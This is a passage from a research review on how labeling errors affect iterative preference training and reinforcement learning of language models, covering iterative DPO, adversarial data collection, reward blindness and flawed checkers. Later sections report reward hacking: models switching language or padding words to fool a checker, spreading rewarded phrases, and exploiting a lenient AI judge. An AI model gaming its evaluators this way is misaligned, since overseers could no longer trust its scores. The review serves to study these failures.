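With clean labels, the iterative version finished 9.4 points ahead. It was well behind after the first round, when it had used only a third of the prompts, so a one-round comparison would have given the opposite result.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the separate preference model with one derived from the chatbot's own probabilities. The iterative version still wrote new answers each round, but its final score fell to 66.8%, so about six of the 9.4 points depended on the separate preference model. They also kept the fixed answers but added the preference model's estimates of how likely each answer was to be the better one. This raised the score on fixed data from 63.3% to 68.0%, closing half of the gap.

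A preference model can help even though it has learned only from the same pairs, and this seems to be partly because it is less prone to memorizing them. When the researchers assigned labels at random, a chatbot trained with DPO memorized nearly all of them, while a separate preference model of the same size could not fit them. A model that cannot memorize individual labels has to rely on patterns that many pairs share, so accidental patterns affect it less when most labels are correct.

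The last row of the table, where 45% of the labels were flipped, is the most relevant to labeling errors. Training on fixed pairs produced a model that beat the starting model only 52% of the time. After three iterative rounds, the model won only 17% of comparisons with the starting model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to the preference model's inaccuracy. Plausibly, the preference model learned some accidental pattern from the noisy labels, and picking the best and worst of eight answers by that pattern strengthened it in every round. In the fixed data, the right and wrong labels mostly cancelled out.

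The experiment shows that the advantage of self-generated data can reverse when the labeler is bad enough, and that further rounds then make the results worse. But the reversal came when 45% of the labels were wrong, which is barely better than tossing a coin, and no sensible developer would knowingly use such labels. At 30%, the iterative version still did better, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary labeling errors make repetition harmful.

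### Earlier evidence on fresh samples

Iterative DPO comes partly from a 2023 follow-up to CRINGE that adapted the CRINGE loss to preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues cite the follow-up as an example of the iterative methods that did better than training on fixed pairs. By 2024, however, published results conflicted on whether fresh samples were necessary.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions under which self-generated failures help. In one artificial task, the best replies were the shortest possible ones, which the starting model rarely wrote. In another, the best replies were of average length, which it wrote all the time. Both tasks used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on labeled pairs. The researchers varied how many replies the model wrote before training on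 them, but kept the size of each training step the same. When the model wrote more replies at once, more of the training used replies from an outdated version of it.

Fresher samples clearly helped when the best replies were initially rare, but made almost no difference when those replies were common. The researchers measured the actual length of the replies as well as the reward model's scores, so the improvement cannot be an artifact of the labeler. They found the same benefit in a more realistic chat task, where a separate reward model scored the replies.

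Tajwar and colleagues' results also support using negative examples in general. Methods that push down the probability of rejected replies tended to beat methods that only imitate accepted ones, and this benefit added to the one from fresh samples. This is compatible with the finding by Pan and colleagues that self-generated rejects add little to imitation, despite the apparent conflict, because the two experiments chose rejects differently. In most of the methods that Tajwar and colleagues tested, a labeler had given the rejected replies low scores, while Pan and colleagues treated the model's replies as rejects by default.

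Tajwar and colleagues' findings also seem to conflict with the two-round experiments. Tajwar's team found fresh samples most useful when a model had to change a lot, but in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* the weakest models did better on fixed pairs. The quality of the fixed answers probably explains much of the difference. In the 2024 chat task, the starting model had written the fixed answers itself, so it could learn little from them that it couldn't learn from its new samples. UltraFeedback's answers came from other models, and PairRM ranked them above Phi-2's own 77% of the time. The number of times the samples are refreshed may matter too. Reinforcement learning can move a weak model toward better replies in many small steps, while a round of DPO on the model's own samples relies on one batch, which may contain hardly any good replies.

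### Twenty rounds with people as labelers

In all the experiments so far, automatic labelers marked the new answers. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran a much longer comparison in which people wrote and labeled every new example. The task was language inference, which means deciding whether a sentence follows from a given text. Paid workers wrote sentences about ten paragraphs under one of three conditions:

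- **No model:** they simply wrote sentences.
- **Static model:** they saw a model's prediction after each sentence and earned a bonus if they fooled it. The model never changed.
- **Updated model:** the bonus was the same, but the researchers retrained the model after every round on everything the group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds. Other workers then labeled every sentence without seeing the writer's answer. A sentence stayed in the data only if all three of these workers agreed or, after a disagreement, four out of five did. Writers earned no bonus for sentences that failed this check.

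People write these sentences and the model only classifies them, so they are not self-generated negatives. But the updated condition follows the model's current failures, as the training loop does, while the static condition keeps targeting the original model's failures. The labeling procedure was the same for all three groups and the model could not influence it, so any advantage for the updated condition must come from the examples and not from a labeler the model has learned to satisfy.

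The researchers tested the trained models on nearly 1,000 sentences about the same paragraphs. They and other specialists had written these sentences without a model. For the first four rounds, the training data written without a model gave the best accuracy. By round 20, the updated condition led with 84.4% accuracy. It produced 26% fewer errors than the condition without a model, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The static condition fell in between, and all the differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

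The workers' sentences may explain why. As the updated model became harder to fool, the workers wrote grammatically more complex sentences, while complexity stayed roughly constant in the other two groups. The final data from the updated condition was also the most varied. This fits both the argument that fixed examples become less useful over time and the slow start, since a small set of varied, difficult examples may be hard to learn from.

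Although the conditions had equal numbers of sentences, examples from the updated condition cost about twice as much as those from the condition without a model, because workers took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run. The benefit carried over to a different, newer model but was smaller. That model's accuracy was 83.1% with examples from the condition without a model, 84.6% with those from the static condition and 85.8% with those from the updated condition. On two standard test sets with other texts, the three conditions did about equally well.

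The checkers discarded 30% of the sentences from the group without a model, 35% from the static group and 37% from the updated group. Looking for examples that a model gets wrong seems to turn up more examples that people disagree on or that the writer mislabeled. The checkers removed these examples, but a training loop with an automatic labeler and no such checks would have kept them.

### A less favorable result from a randomized study

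In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, either without a model or with a bonus for fooling one of two models. They collected the questions in one round. Within each comparison, the datasets had the same number of questions per passage, about 11,000 in total with one model and 15,000 with the other.

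Training on the questions written to fool a model helped on tests that other researchers had written to fool models, raising one model's score by 6 to 10 points, but it hurt on most other tests. BERT, one of the two models that workers had tried to fool, did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

The questions that fooled the model were the worst training data. On SQuAD, a widely used question-answering test, BERT gave exactly the right answer 42.6% of the time after training only on these questions, compared with 51.9% after training on a random selection of the same workers' questions, whether or not they fooled the model, and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions.

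One reason may be that the successful questions were less varied. The workers seem to have noticed that the model handled dates and people well, and they asked fewer "when" and "who" questions. Another reason may be wrong labels. Checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions, and a question with a wrong reference answer counts as a failure even when the model answers it correctly. The study does not separate the two explanations, but both are risks for any training set made only of failures.

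This study and the 20-round one, which disagree, differ in how densely their examples cover the material. The question writers produced about three training questions per passage, while the sentence writers produced about 700 usable sentences per paragraph, and their test covered the same ten paragraphs. The studies also differ in repetition and label checking. The number of examples cannot explain the disagreement, since even the smaller question datasets were larger than anything Wallace and colleagues collected. The two studies suggest that following a model's failures helps when many rounds cover a limited area thoroughly and people check the labels. Neither found that it helps in general on unrelated material.

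### Beyond three rounds

Among these studies, only Wallace and colleagues tracked fixed and updated conditions separately for more than three rounds, and they used a classifier and examples written by people. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compared the conditions for two rounds, and Zhang and colleagues did so for three. Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot through three rounds of CRINGE but did not train a parallel version on static negatives. Tajwar and colleagues refreshed their samples many times in their reinforcement-learning runs, but they varied how fresh the model's own replies were and did not compare them with static negatives over the same number of updates.

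The longest experiment had reliable labels but no self-generated text, and the experiments with self-generated text were short. None of these experiments compares self-generated with static negatives over five or ten rounds while keeping the same automatic labeler. A small, consistent labeling error would have the most time to build up under those conditions.

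## How does the mix of labeling errors change as the model improves?

Arithmetic can partly substitute for the missing long experiment. If developers repeat the training loop with a fixed labeler, the outputs it judges still change, because each round removes some kinds of failure and leaves others. Its labels can therefore become much less reliable.

Let p be the share of outputs that are bad, r the labeler's recall, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly marks bad. Out of all outputs, a fraction rp are bad and flagged, and a fraction f(1 − p) are good and flagged, so

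precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Precision therefore falls as training lowers p. It reaches 50% when caught failures and false alarms are equally common, at p = f/(r + f). For a labeler with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, this happens when 5.3% of outputs are bad. Below that point, most of the outputs the labeler marks bad are good.

This calculation is too optimistic because it assumes the labeler's recall stays fixed. Training removes the failures that the labeler catches, so the ones it misses make up a growing share of those that remain.

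### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 700 are good and 300 are bad. The labeler catches the 270 bad replies that are crude insults and misses the 30 that are sarcastic. Sarcasm is a blind spot, a recognizable kind of bad output that the labeler consistently accepts. The labeler also flags 5% of the good replies at random. Each round of training replaces 80% of the crude insults with good replies.

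| Per 1,000 replies | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 270 | 54 | 11 |
| Failures missed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Good replies | 700 | 916 | 959 |
| False alarms among the good replies | 35 | 46 | 48 |
| Precision | 88.5% | 54% | 18% |
| Recall | 90% | 64% | 26% |
| Measured failure rate (all flagged replies) | 30.5% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| True failure rate | 30.0% | 8.4% | 4.1% |

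Precision fell largely because the chatbot improved a great deal. Even if recall had stayed at 90%, precision in round 2 would have dropped to 43%. The loss of recall accounts for the rest of the fall to 18%.

The labeler's overall accuracy falls only from 93.5% in round 0 to 92.2% in round 2, so a developer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice a problem. The measured failure rate is also misleading. It can't fall much below 5%, because the random false alarms persist, and the true rate can't fall below 3%, because training doesn't reduce the sarcasm. A careful developer might correct the measured rate using the recall and false-alarm rate from an audit before training. In round 2 this correction gives a failure rate of 1.0%, about a quarter of the true rate, because it assumes the labeler still catches 90% of failures.

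The harm from the low precision depends on how training weights the examples. The number of false alarms rises only from 35 to 48, so if every flagged reply has the same influence in every round, the total push against good replies grows only modestly. If each round instead trains on a fixed number of negatives, four fifths of the push in round 2 is against good replies. A loop that keeps all its old examples, as CRINGE does, is less affected, because 72% of its negatives from the three batches together would be correct.

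### False alarms that the model can learn to avoid

The example treats false alarms as random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors, which depend only on whether the output is good, from systematic ones, which depend on some other property of the output or the prompt. A model can't learn to avoid random false alarms, but it can learn to avoid systematic ones, such as those from a classifier that flags harmless remarks about whiskey.

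Suppose all 35 false alarms in the example are of this kind and training removes 80% of them each round, as it does with the insults. False alarms then fall from 35 to 7 to about 1, and precision stays at 88.5%, so precision does not have to fall as the model improves. Recall still drops to 26% because nothing has changed for the sarcastic replies. The measured failure rate drops to 1.2% while the true rate is 4.1%, so the labeler's figures make the chatbot look better than it is. The chatbot has also stopped saying certain harmless things, which neither failure rate measures.

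Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case with a checker that rejected correct answers to arithmetic problems whenever they were in English. One small model learned to answer in Chinese. Another added repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then learned the arithmetic, after a delay. The researchers counted an answer as successful if the number was correct, regardless of language, though the language would matter a good deal to an English-speaking user.

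### What replaces the failures?

The worked example also assumes that good replies replace every insult that training removes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained models on math problems only by making wrong answers less likely. On one test, Qwen3-4B then solved 94.0% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 93.9% after reinforcement learning on both right and wrong answers. As in unlikelihood training, the probability taken from a wrong token went mostly to other plausible tokens, and many of these were right when the model was already good at mathematics.

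The same mechanism can also make failures that the labeler misses more common. As a simplification, suppose the probability that insults lose is spread over the other replies in proportion to how common they are. Sarcasm makes up 30 of the other 730 replies, so it gets about 4% of the lost probability. Once the insults are gone, sarcasm has risen from 30 to 41 replies per 1,000. This growth is modest, and it stops when there are no insults left to replace.

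The average can hide much worse results on particular prompts. Suppose the chatbot answers one user's complaint with a crude insult 60% of the time, sarcasm 30% and a polite reply 10%. If training removes the insults and divides their probability between the other two replies in proportion to their current shares, the chatbot will be sarcastic 75% of the time. Training with plain log p would make the result even more lopsided, for the reason given in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. *ExPO* (2025) similarly argues that penalties alone work well only if the model already gives correct outputs a high probability.

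The number of missed failures can also fall, because training on one output affects similar outputs. If the chatbot's internal features for sarcasm resemble those for insults, making insults less likely tends to make sarcasm less likely too. Suppose each round removes 40% of the sarcastic replies along with 80% of the insults. By round 2, about 11 of each remain, so recall is 50% instead of 26% and the true failure rate is 2.2%. Recall falls whenever missed failures decline more slowly than caught ones, which seems likely to be the usual case, but how far it falls depends on how well the training generalizes.

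Gupta and Joshi cite an automatic checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. No one had trained the stronger model against that checker, so better models' mistakes may simply be harder to catch. This would add to the effect in the example.

### Reward blindness

*Reward Blindness* (Muraleedharan Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which reinforcement learning does nothing to correct a model's error. The paper studies models that turn questions into database queries. Asked how many female students are enrolled, a model might write a query that needlessly brings in a table of courses. The query returns the right number, so a labeler that compares only the results accepts it. But the query is slower than necessary and may break if someone reorganizes the database.

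The argument behind their theorem has four steps:

1. An output's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely.
2. Divide the model's outputs into those that contain the error and those that don't.
3. If the labeler gives both groups the same average reward, the average advantage in each group is zero.
4. Training then has no systematic tendency, on account of the error itself, to make it rarer or more common.

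The theorem predicts that such an error will persist, not that it will grow. Its frequency can still change by chance, or because the error tends to occur with something the labeler does reward or penalize.

Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two types of error. Needless joins, like the one with the course table, were in 20% of queries at the start and never changed the result. Errors in the filtering conditions were in 30% of queries at the start and changed the result nine times out of ten. After 2,000 training steps, needless joins were still in 20% of queries, while filtering errors had fallen to 0.4%.

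The researchers simulated the model as two adjustable numbers, the probabilities of the two errors, rather than training a language model. The errors occurred independently, and the simulation included no resemblance between join errors and filtering errors, so training could not affect joins that way. The result therefore confirms the algebra but gives no evidence about how often real models meet its conditions.

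In another version, 30% of the needless joins changed the result. The frequency of needless joins fell to 0.054 after 500 steps, compared with 0.021 when the reward included a direct check for them. A less reliable check, which wrongly flagged 20% of queries without a needless join and missed 10% of those with one, still lowered the frequency to 0.033. The labeler could penalize only the joins that changed the result, but this also reduced the other 70% because a single probability governed both kinds. A real model that had learned to distinguish the two kinds might stop producing the joins that change the result and keep producing the others.

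The chatbot example also does not meet the theorem's condition, which is stricter than it may appear. In the simulation, a needless join could occur in any query, right or wrong, so it made no difference to the average reward. In the chatbot, sarcasm takes the place of an insult. The labeler accepts every sarcastic reply but only 69% of the other replies in round 0, so sarcasm scores above average. Sarcasm can therefore rise from 30 to 41 while the insults disappear, even though the labeler treats it no better than a polite reply.

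Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues also give an approximate formula for how quickly an error becomes less common. The decline is faster when there is a larger gap in average reward between outputs with the error and outputs without it. Because they define the gap as an absolute value, the formula always predicts a decline. If the error raises the reward, as sarcasm does here, the formula's sign has to be reversed.

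### When do missed failures grow?

For a missed failure to keep growing after the visible failures have gone, the model must sometimes produce it, and it must score higher than the outputs it competes with. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a version of this for models that imitate their own selected outputs. In each round, the model writes several candidates, a selector picks one, favoring those with higher scores, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. With many candidates, one round changes the probability of an output as follows:

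new probability = old probability × e^score / (average of e^score over all outputs)

If one output scores 0.1 higher than another, the odds in its favor rise by a factor of 1.105 each round, and by a factor of 148 over 50 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges on the highest-scoring outputs that the starting model could produce. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the result to selectors with differing preferences, again assuming that the starting model sometimes produces the top-scoring outputs.

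In this model, outputs that tie for the highest score keep their relative proportions. If the labeler scores sarcasm and politeness the same, sarcasm keeps its share of the accepted replies, but if it scores sarcasm even slightly higher, sarcasm eventually takes over.

Random false alarms make a labeler favor sarcastic replies over polite ones, even if its only verdicts are good and bad. In the chatbot example, the labeler accepts 100% of sarcastic replies and 95% of good ones. If each new model imitates only the accepted replies, the ratio of sarcastic to good replies rises by about 5% per round. Sarcasm makes up 4.8% of replies after three rounds, 6.7% after ten, 36% after 50 and 88% after 100. Without false alarms, sarcasm's share would level off at about 4%.

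This process is slow, so the two or three rounds in most experiments would hardly reveal it. It also requires the labeler to miss every sarcastic reply, since catching even one in ten would make sarcasm less common. And it assumes that each model trains only on its predecessor's accepted outputs. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if every round also includes a fixed share of reference data, the model can move only a limited distance from that data.

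A labeler can also push the model past the right answer without having a distinct blind spot. Suppose the right value of some quantity is 10 and the labeler accepts anything between 9 and 13. A model whose guesses center on 8 improves at first, because the labeler rejects its lowest guesses. When the guesses center on 10, the labeler still rejects more low guesses than high ones, so the next model's guesses center slightly above 10. The process stops at 11, the middle of the accepted range. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general form of this for linear regression, a method of fitting a line to data. A stricter or laxer labeler changes how fast the model converges but not where it ends up. Early gains can therefore level off or reverse, even though most of the labeler's rejections are correct.

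### Growth in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare it to natural selection, because types of output with above-average rewards become more common and the rest become rarer. Their main result uses the number

J = share of good outputs accepted − share of bad outputs accepted

When J is positive, bad outputs decline toward zero. Labeling errors only slow the decline. Training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect labeler. When J is zero, the model doesn't improve, and when J is negative, bad outputs increase until they dominate.

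Rad and colleagues' prediction about where training ends up assumes that misses are random, so that every bad output is equally likely to be accepted. The chatbot's labeler violates this assumption because its misses are all sarcasm. It starts with J = 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, but as the insults disappear, the share of bad replies it accepts rises from 10% to 36%, 74%, 93% and 99% over four rounds. J therefore falls to 0.59, 0.21 and 0.02, then drops slightly below zero in round 4. Rad and colleagues note that when the error rates change, their equation gives only the current direction of learning. The same labeler can thus improve the chatbot for several rounds and then begin, very weakly, to make it worse.

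Their analysis also implies that when the labeler accepts several types of output equally, imitation preserves their proportions, while reinforcement learning increasingly favors the most common type. The model samples that type most often and so reinforces it most, and over time it replaces the others. On the prompt where sarcasm starts out three times as likely as politeness, sarcasm would eventually replace politeness. Sarcasm would become rarer on a prompt where the polite reply is more common, even though the labeler never rejects sarcasm.

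In this idealized model, the outcome depends on the probability of each distinct reply, not the total for all good replies. Suppose ten different polite replies have a probability of 3% each, and one stock sarcastic line has 5%. The sarcastic line wins, although polite replies are six times as common overall. Real models learn about similar replies together, which should help the polite ones, so this is better seen as a possible failure than as a forecast.

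Under either theory, a type of output whose starting probability is zero never appears. In practice, much the same is true of very rare types, because the model seldom samples them. Egashira and colleagues tested how much the starting frequency matters by rewarding any arithmetic answer that contained a chosen phrase, even if the answer was wrong. They recorded how common the phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were correct more or less often than average. Phrases that were common at the start spread regardless of how often the answers containing them were correct. Rare phrases that tended to appear in correct answers also spread, because training on correct answers made them more common. Rare phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers became rarer, even though the checker would have rewarded every use.

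Gupta and Joshi call a systematic miss "exploitable" if the model can produce the outputs that trigger it often enough for training to reinforce them. "Reachable" is a plainer word that doesn't imply intent. They note that no theory like Rad and colleagues' yet exists for reachable errors in this kind of reinforcement learning. They also cite one training run in which the misses of a real, incomplete set of program tests did not increase over 800 steps.

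### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Some wrong labels have little effect on training, and a few improve it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, derive this from the way an output's score changes during reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, where different outputs share no features, the rate of change is

change in score = probability of the output × advantage of the output

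An incorrect reward is therefore usually harmless if it is still below the average at the start of training. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1, the average is 0, and an insult that deserves −1 gets −0.3. Training still makes the insult less likely. An incorrect reward is also harmless, at least for a while, if the model rarely produces the output that receives it.

The helpful errors involve mediocre outputs. In one simulation, the best output earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre output started out more likely than the best one, training first concentrated on it and stalled there, because its higher probability more than made up for its smaller advantage. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre output a reward of −1, the model moved straight toward the best one. They prove that correct rewards can delay this progress for arbitrarily long if the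 best output is rare enough at the start.

For the rude chatbot, the mediocre output might be a reply that ignores the user's complaint and asks about pets. This reply is not hostile, so flagging it is a false alarm. But the false alarm could still help the chatbot learn to respond sensibly, if it sometimes does so already. That benefit disappears if the labeler flags the sensible replies too. The damage from false alarms therefore depends on which non-hostile replies the labeler flags, and can't be judged from the 18% precision alone.

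Missed failures are more often harmful when the labeler has only two verdicts. A missed failure then gets the full reward, which can never be below average, so it is harmless only if it is rare. With graded rewards, a bad output can do harm even when it scores below the best one. If its reward is middling and it starts out more likely than the best output, training may stall on it, as it does on a mediocre output.

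The theory covers a single prompt and a simplified model, and it replaces random samples with exact averages. An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B gives it some support. Each reply had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was initially much easier for the model, giving half the reward for satisfying either one could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only replies that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. This did not happen with every pair of constraints.

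Shang and colleagues also used the theory to predict which of 13 reward models would train the best chatbots. Ignoring errors that were probably harmless usually improved the predictions, but the correlation between the predictions and the results stayed below 0.4. Developers therefore can't yet rely on the theory to decide which labeling errors to leave alone.

The guarantee for rare outputs also weakens as training continues. For an incorrectly rewarded output to remain provably harmless, its starting probability has to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts, so an error that makes no difference in a short run may matter over many rounds.

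## Has repeated training been seen to concentrate on the labeler's errors?

Repeated training has concentrated on the labeler's errors in some experiments, while in others the errors stayed about as common as at the start. Most of the direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, where a run of several hundred steps repeats the cycle far more often than the two or three rounds of most chatbot experiments. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the outputs the checker misjudges.

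Many error rates in this literature come from audits of a fixed set of outputs, which can't show whether training makes errors more common. Neither can tests that swap in a stronger model without any training, such as the earlier one in which a checker caught fewer of the stronger model's mistakes. That checker also wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. Audits may therefore understate the errors that a model would encounter during training, but Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

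### Good answers that count as bad

Gupta and Joshi report that in one audit, 38.5% of the 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected were correct. Most of these errors came from differences in language, formatting or notation, as when the answer key has 1/2 and the model writes 0.5. The "bad" labels therefore had a precision of 61.5%, about the same as the toxicity classifier described earlier. The errors affected training modestly, as a model trained on the checker's labels learned more slowly at first and finished with a score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when the researchers corrected the wrong rejections.

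Checkers that compare an answer with a key seldom accept wrong answers, but they do reject correct ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65%.

Retrieval models have a similar problem with "hard negatives", the passages that look most like answers but are not marked as answers. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to screen the hard negatives in a widely used training collection, and GPT-4o to recheck every example that the smaller model flagged. In MS MARCO, the largest dataset, 326,301 of 485,823 training examples (67%, although the paper's text gives 56%) contained at least one "negative" that answered the query. In a dataset of scientific papers, the share was about 3%.

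In these figures, an example counts as affected if at least one of its passages is mislabeled. An MS MARCO example has about 25 negatives, and most of the affected examples had only one or two mislabeled ones, so perhaps one in twenty negatives was mislabeled.

Thakur and colleagues then trained two retrieval models on three versions of the data. The table gives nDCG@10, a measure of how well a model ranks its first ten results, where 1 is perfect.

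| Test sets | Original labels | Wrong negatives deleted | Wrong negatives relabeled as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, all 16 | 0.508 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| E5, the 7 unlike the training data | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.445 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 16 | 0.504 | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the 7 unlike the training data | 0.441 | 0.433 | 0.454 |

Relabeling helped in every row. Deleting the wrong negatives helped E5 a little and made Qwen slightly worse. Most of the gain from relabeling therefore seems to have come from the added correct passages, and less from no longer pushing good passages away.

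Hard negatives often come from the top results of the retriever being trained. A better retriever should therefore supply more passages that are relevant but unmarked, and precision should fall as it did in the worked example with the rude chatbot. But Thakur and colleagues and Choi and colleagues each corrected an existing collection once, and neither team measured precision over successive rounds. The prediction that false alarms take over as a model improves therefore still rests mostly on arithmetic.

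### Why random errors usually do little harm

The number J from Rad and colleagues' analysis can also be written in terms of the two kinds of error:

J = 1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate

If a labeler reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.2, and the model should still learn the right thing at roughly a fifth of the usual speed.

Experiments mostly support this. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, while correct rewards brought it to 75.9%. When the researchers reversed the rewards on 50% of the questions, where J is zero, the model learned nothing.

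J does not fully predict how labeling errors affect training, however. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. Misses also did somewhat more harm than false alarms at the same J. In coding experiments with J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were misses, compared with 20.8 with a perfect labeler. And when training has a fixed budget, slower learning means a worse final model. In one set of experiments, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model.

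The MATH-500 result may also overstate how much noise a model can tolerate. Random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. Given 60% of a problem's text, it could complete the rest for 55% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for only 4%. Others attribute the gains to details of the training algorithm or to the strength of the model, and the question remains open. Under any of these explanations, improvement on this test is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards.

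### Errors planted on purpose

The studies above made the labeler's errors random. Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker, which let them track both the model's true accuracy and the checker's error rate at every step. When the checker had no planted errors, their models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct.

Moderate random errors delayed learning but usually had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true when the checker systematically rejected some correct answers, such as those in English. The effects were worse when it accepted kinds of wrong answers that the models could learn to produce. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers because the model's answers had become roughly right. Almost every answer then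 earned the full reward, and the model stopped improving.

In versions like the one described earlier, the checker rewarded a chosen feature of the wording even in wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy leveled off at 64% when the feature accompanied sound working. When it accompanied careless answering, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 86% with the perfect checker. A feature that earned the reward only half the time did not spread.

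The checker's initial error rate did not predict which of these would happen. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, by allowing only those above or only those below the right answer. The checker made fewer errors at first, but training went worse. This fits the earlier example in which a lopsided range drew the model's guesses past the right value.

J did not predict the collapse any better. The checker in the collapsed run never rejected a right answer and at first accepted few wrong ones, so J began close to 1. J cannot fall below zero when no right answers are rejected, so by Rad and colleagues' rule accuracy should never have declined. The rule treats learning as a competition between separate outputs, but a neural network learns patterns that many outputs share. The checker rewarded every answer that followed one such pattern, and most of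 those answers were wrong.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used planted errors with an AI judge and open-ended writing instead of arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, models learned to exploit six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to find biases that had less to do with the task.

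Experiments with planted errors show that repeated training can concentrate on a labeler's errors, but the researchers chose those errors partly because a model could find them. Ordinary labelers' errors may be harder for a model to find.

### A lenient judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of natural misses that grew during training, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and an AI judge decided which criteria the answer met. A miss occurs when the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet.

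The study compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used a panel of three frontier models from different companies as an independent check. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria, and 10% of its verdicts were misses. The strong judge agreed on 92%, and 5% of its verdicts were misses.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited to the model that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise on medical questions under the weak judge.

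Part of this rise could occur even if the number of wrong credits stayed constant. As the model satisfies more criteria, it has fewer real improvements left to make, so wrong credits become a larger share of new credits. Verdicts that switch back and forth between checkpoints would add to this, because the measure counts a criterion as new each time the judge goes back to crediting it. But the model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test. Its score peaked at step 200, and it had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the strong judge, the model was still improving at the end.

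Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted about 53,000 cases in which the judge wrongly gave credit by cause. The judge accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answers only implied, or accepted answers that were merely on the right topic. These three causes were about equally common, and their proportions hardly changed during training. The strong judge made the same mistakes in the same proportions, but about a seventh as often. So the model seems to have produced more of the vague, broad answers that both judges tended to over-credit, rather than settling on one peculiar trick.

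The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but they are language models and may share some of the judges' leniency. The unanimity rule makes the measured share a lower bound on what the panel would call wrong, but not necessarily on what doctors would call wrong.

Using a better judge also did not correct for flaws in the rubrics. Even after training with the strong judge, other AI judges that did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of the questions. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Here the written criteria themselves did not match the intended standard, so even a labeler that applied them perfectly would have enforced the same flaw.

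Some natural judges fail more abruptly. Gupta and Joshi describe one run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock phrase, which the judge accepted. With another judge, 5 of 10 otherwise identical training runs on mathematics collapsed, most of them within about 170 steps. In the other 5, the model never produced outputs that exploited the error, so a single successful run is poor evidence that a labeler is safe to train against.

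### When the model's own majority is the labeler

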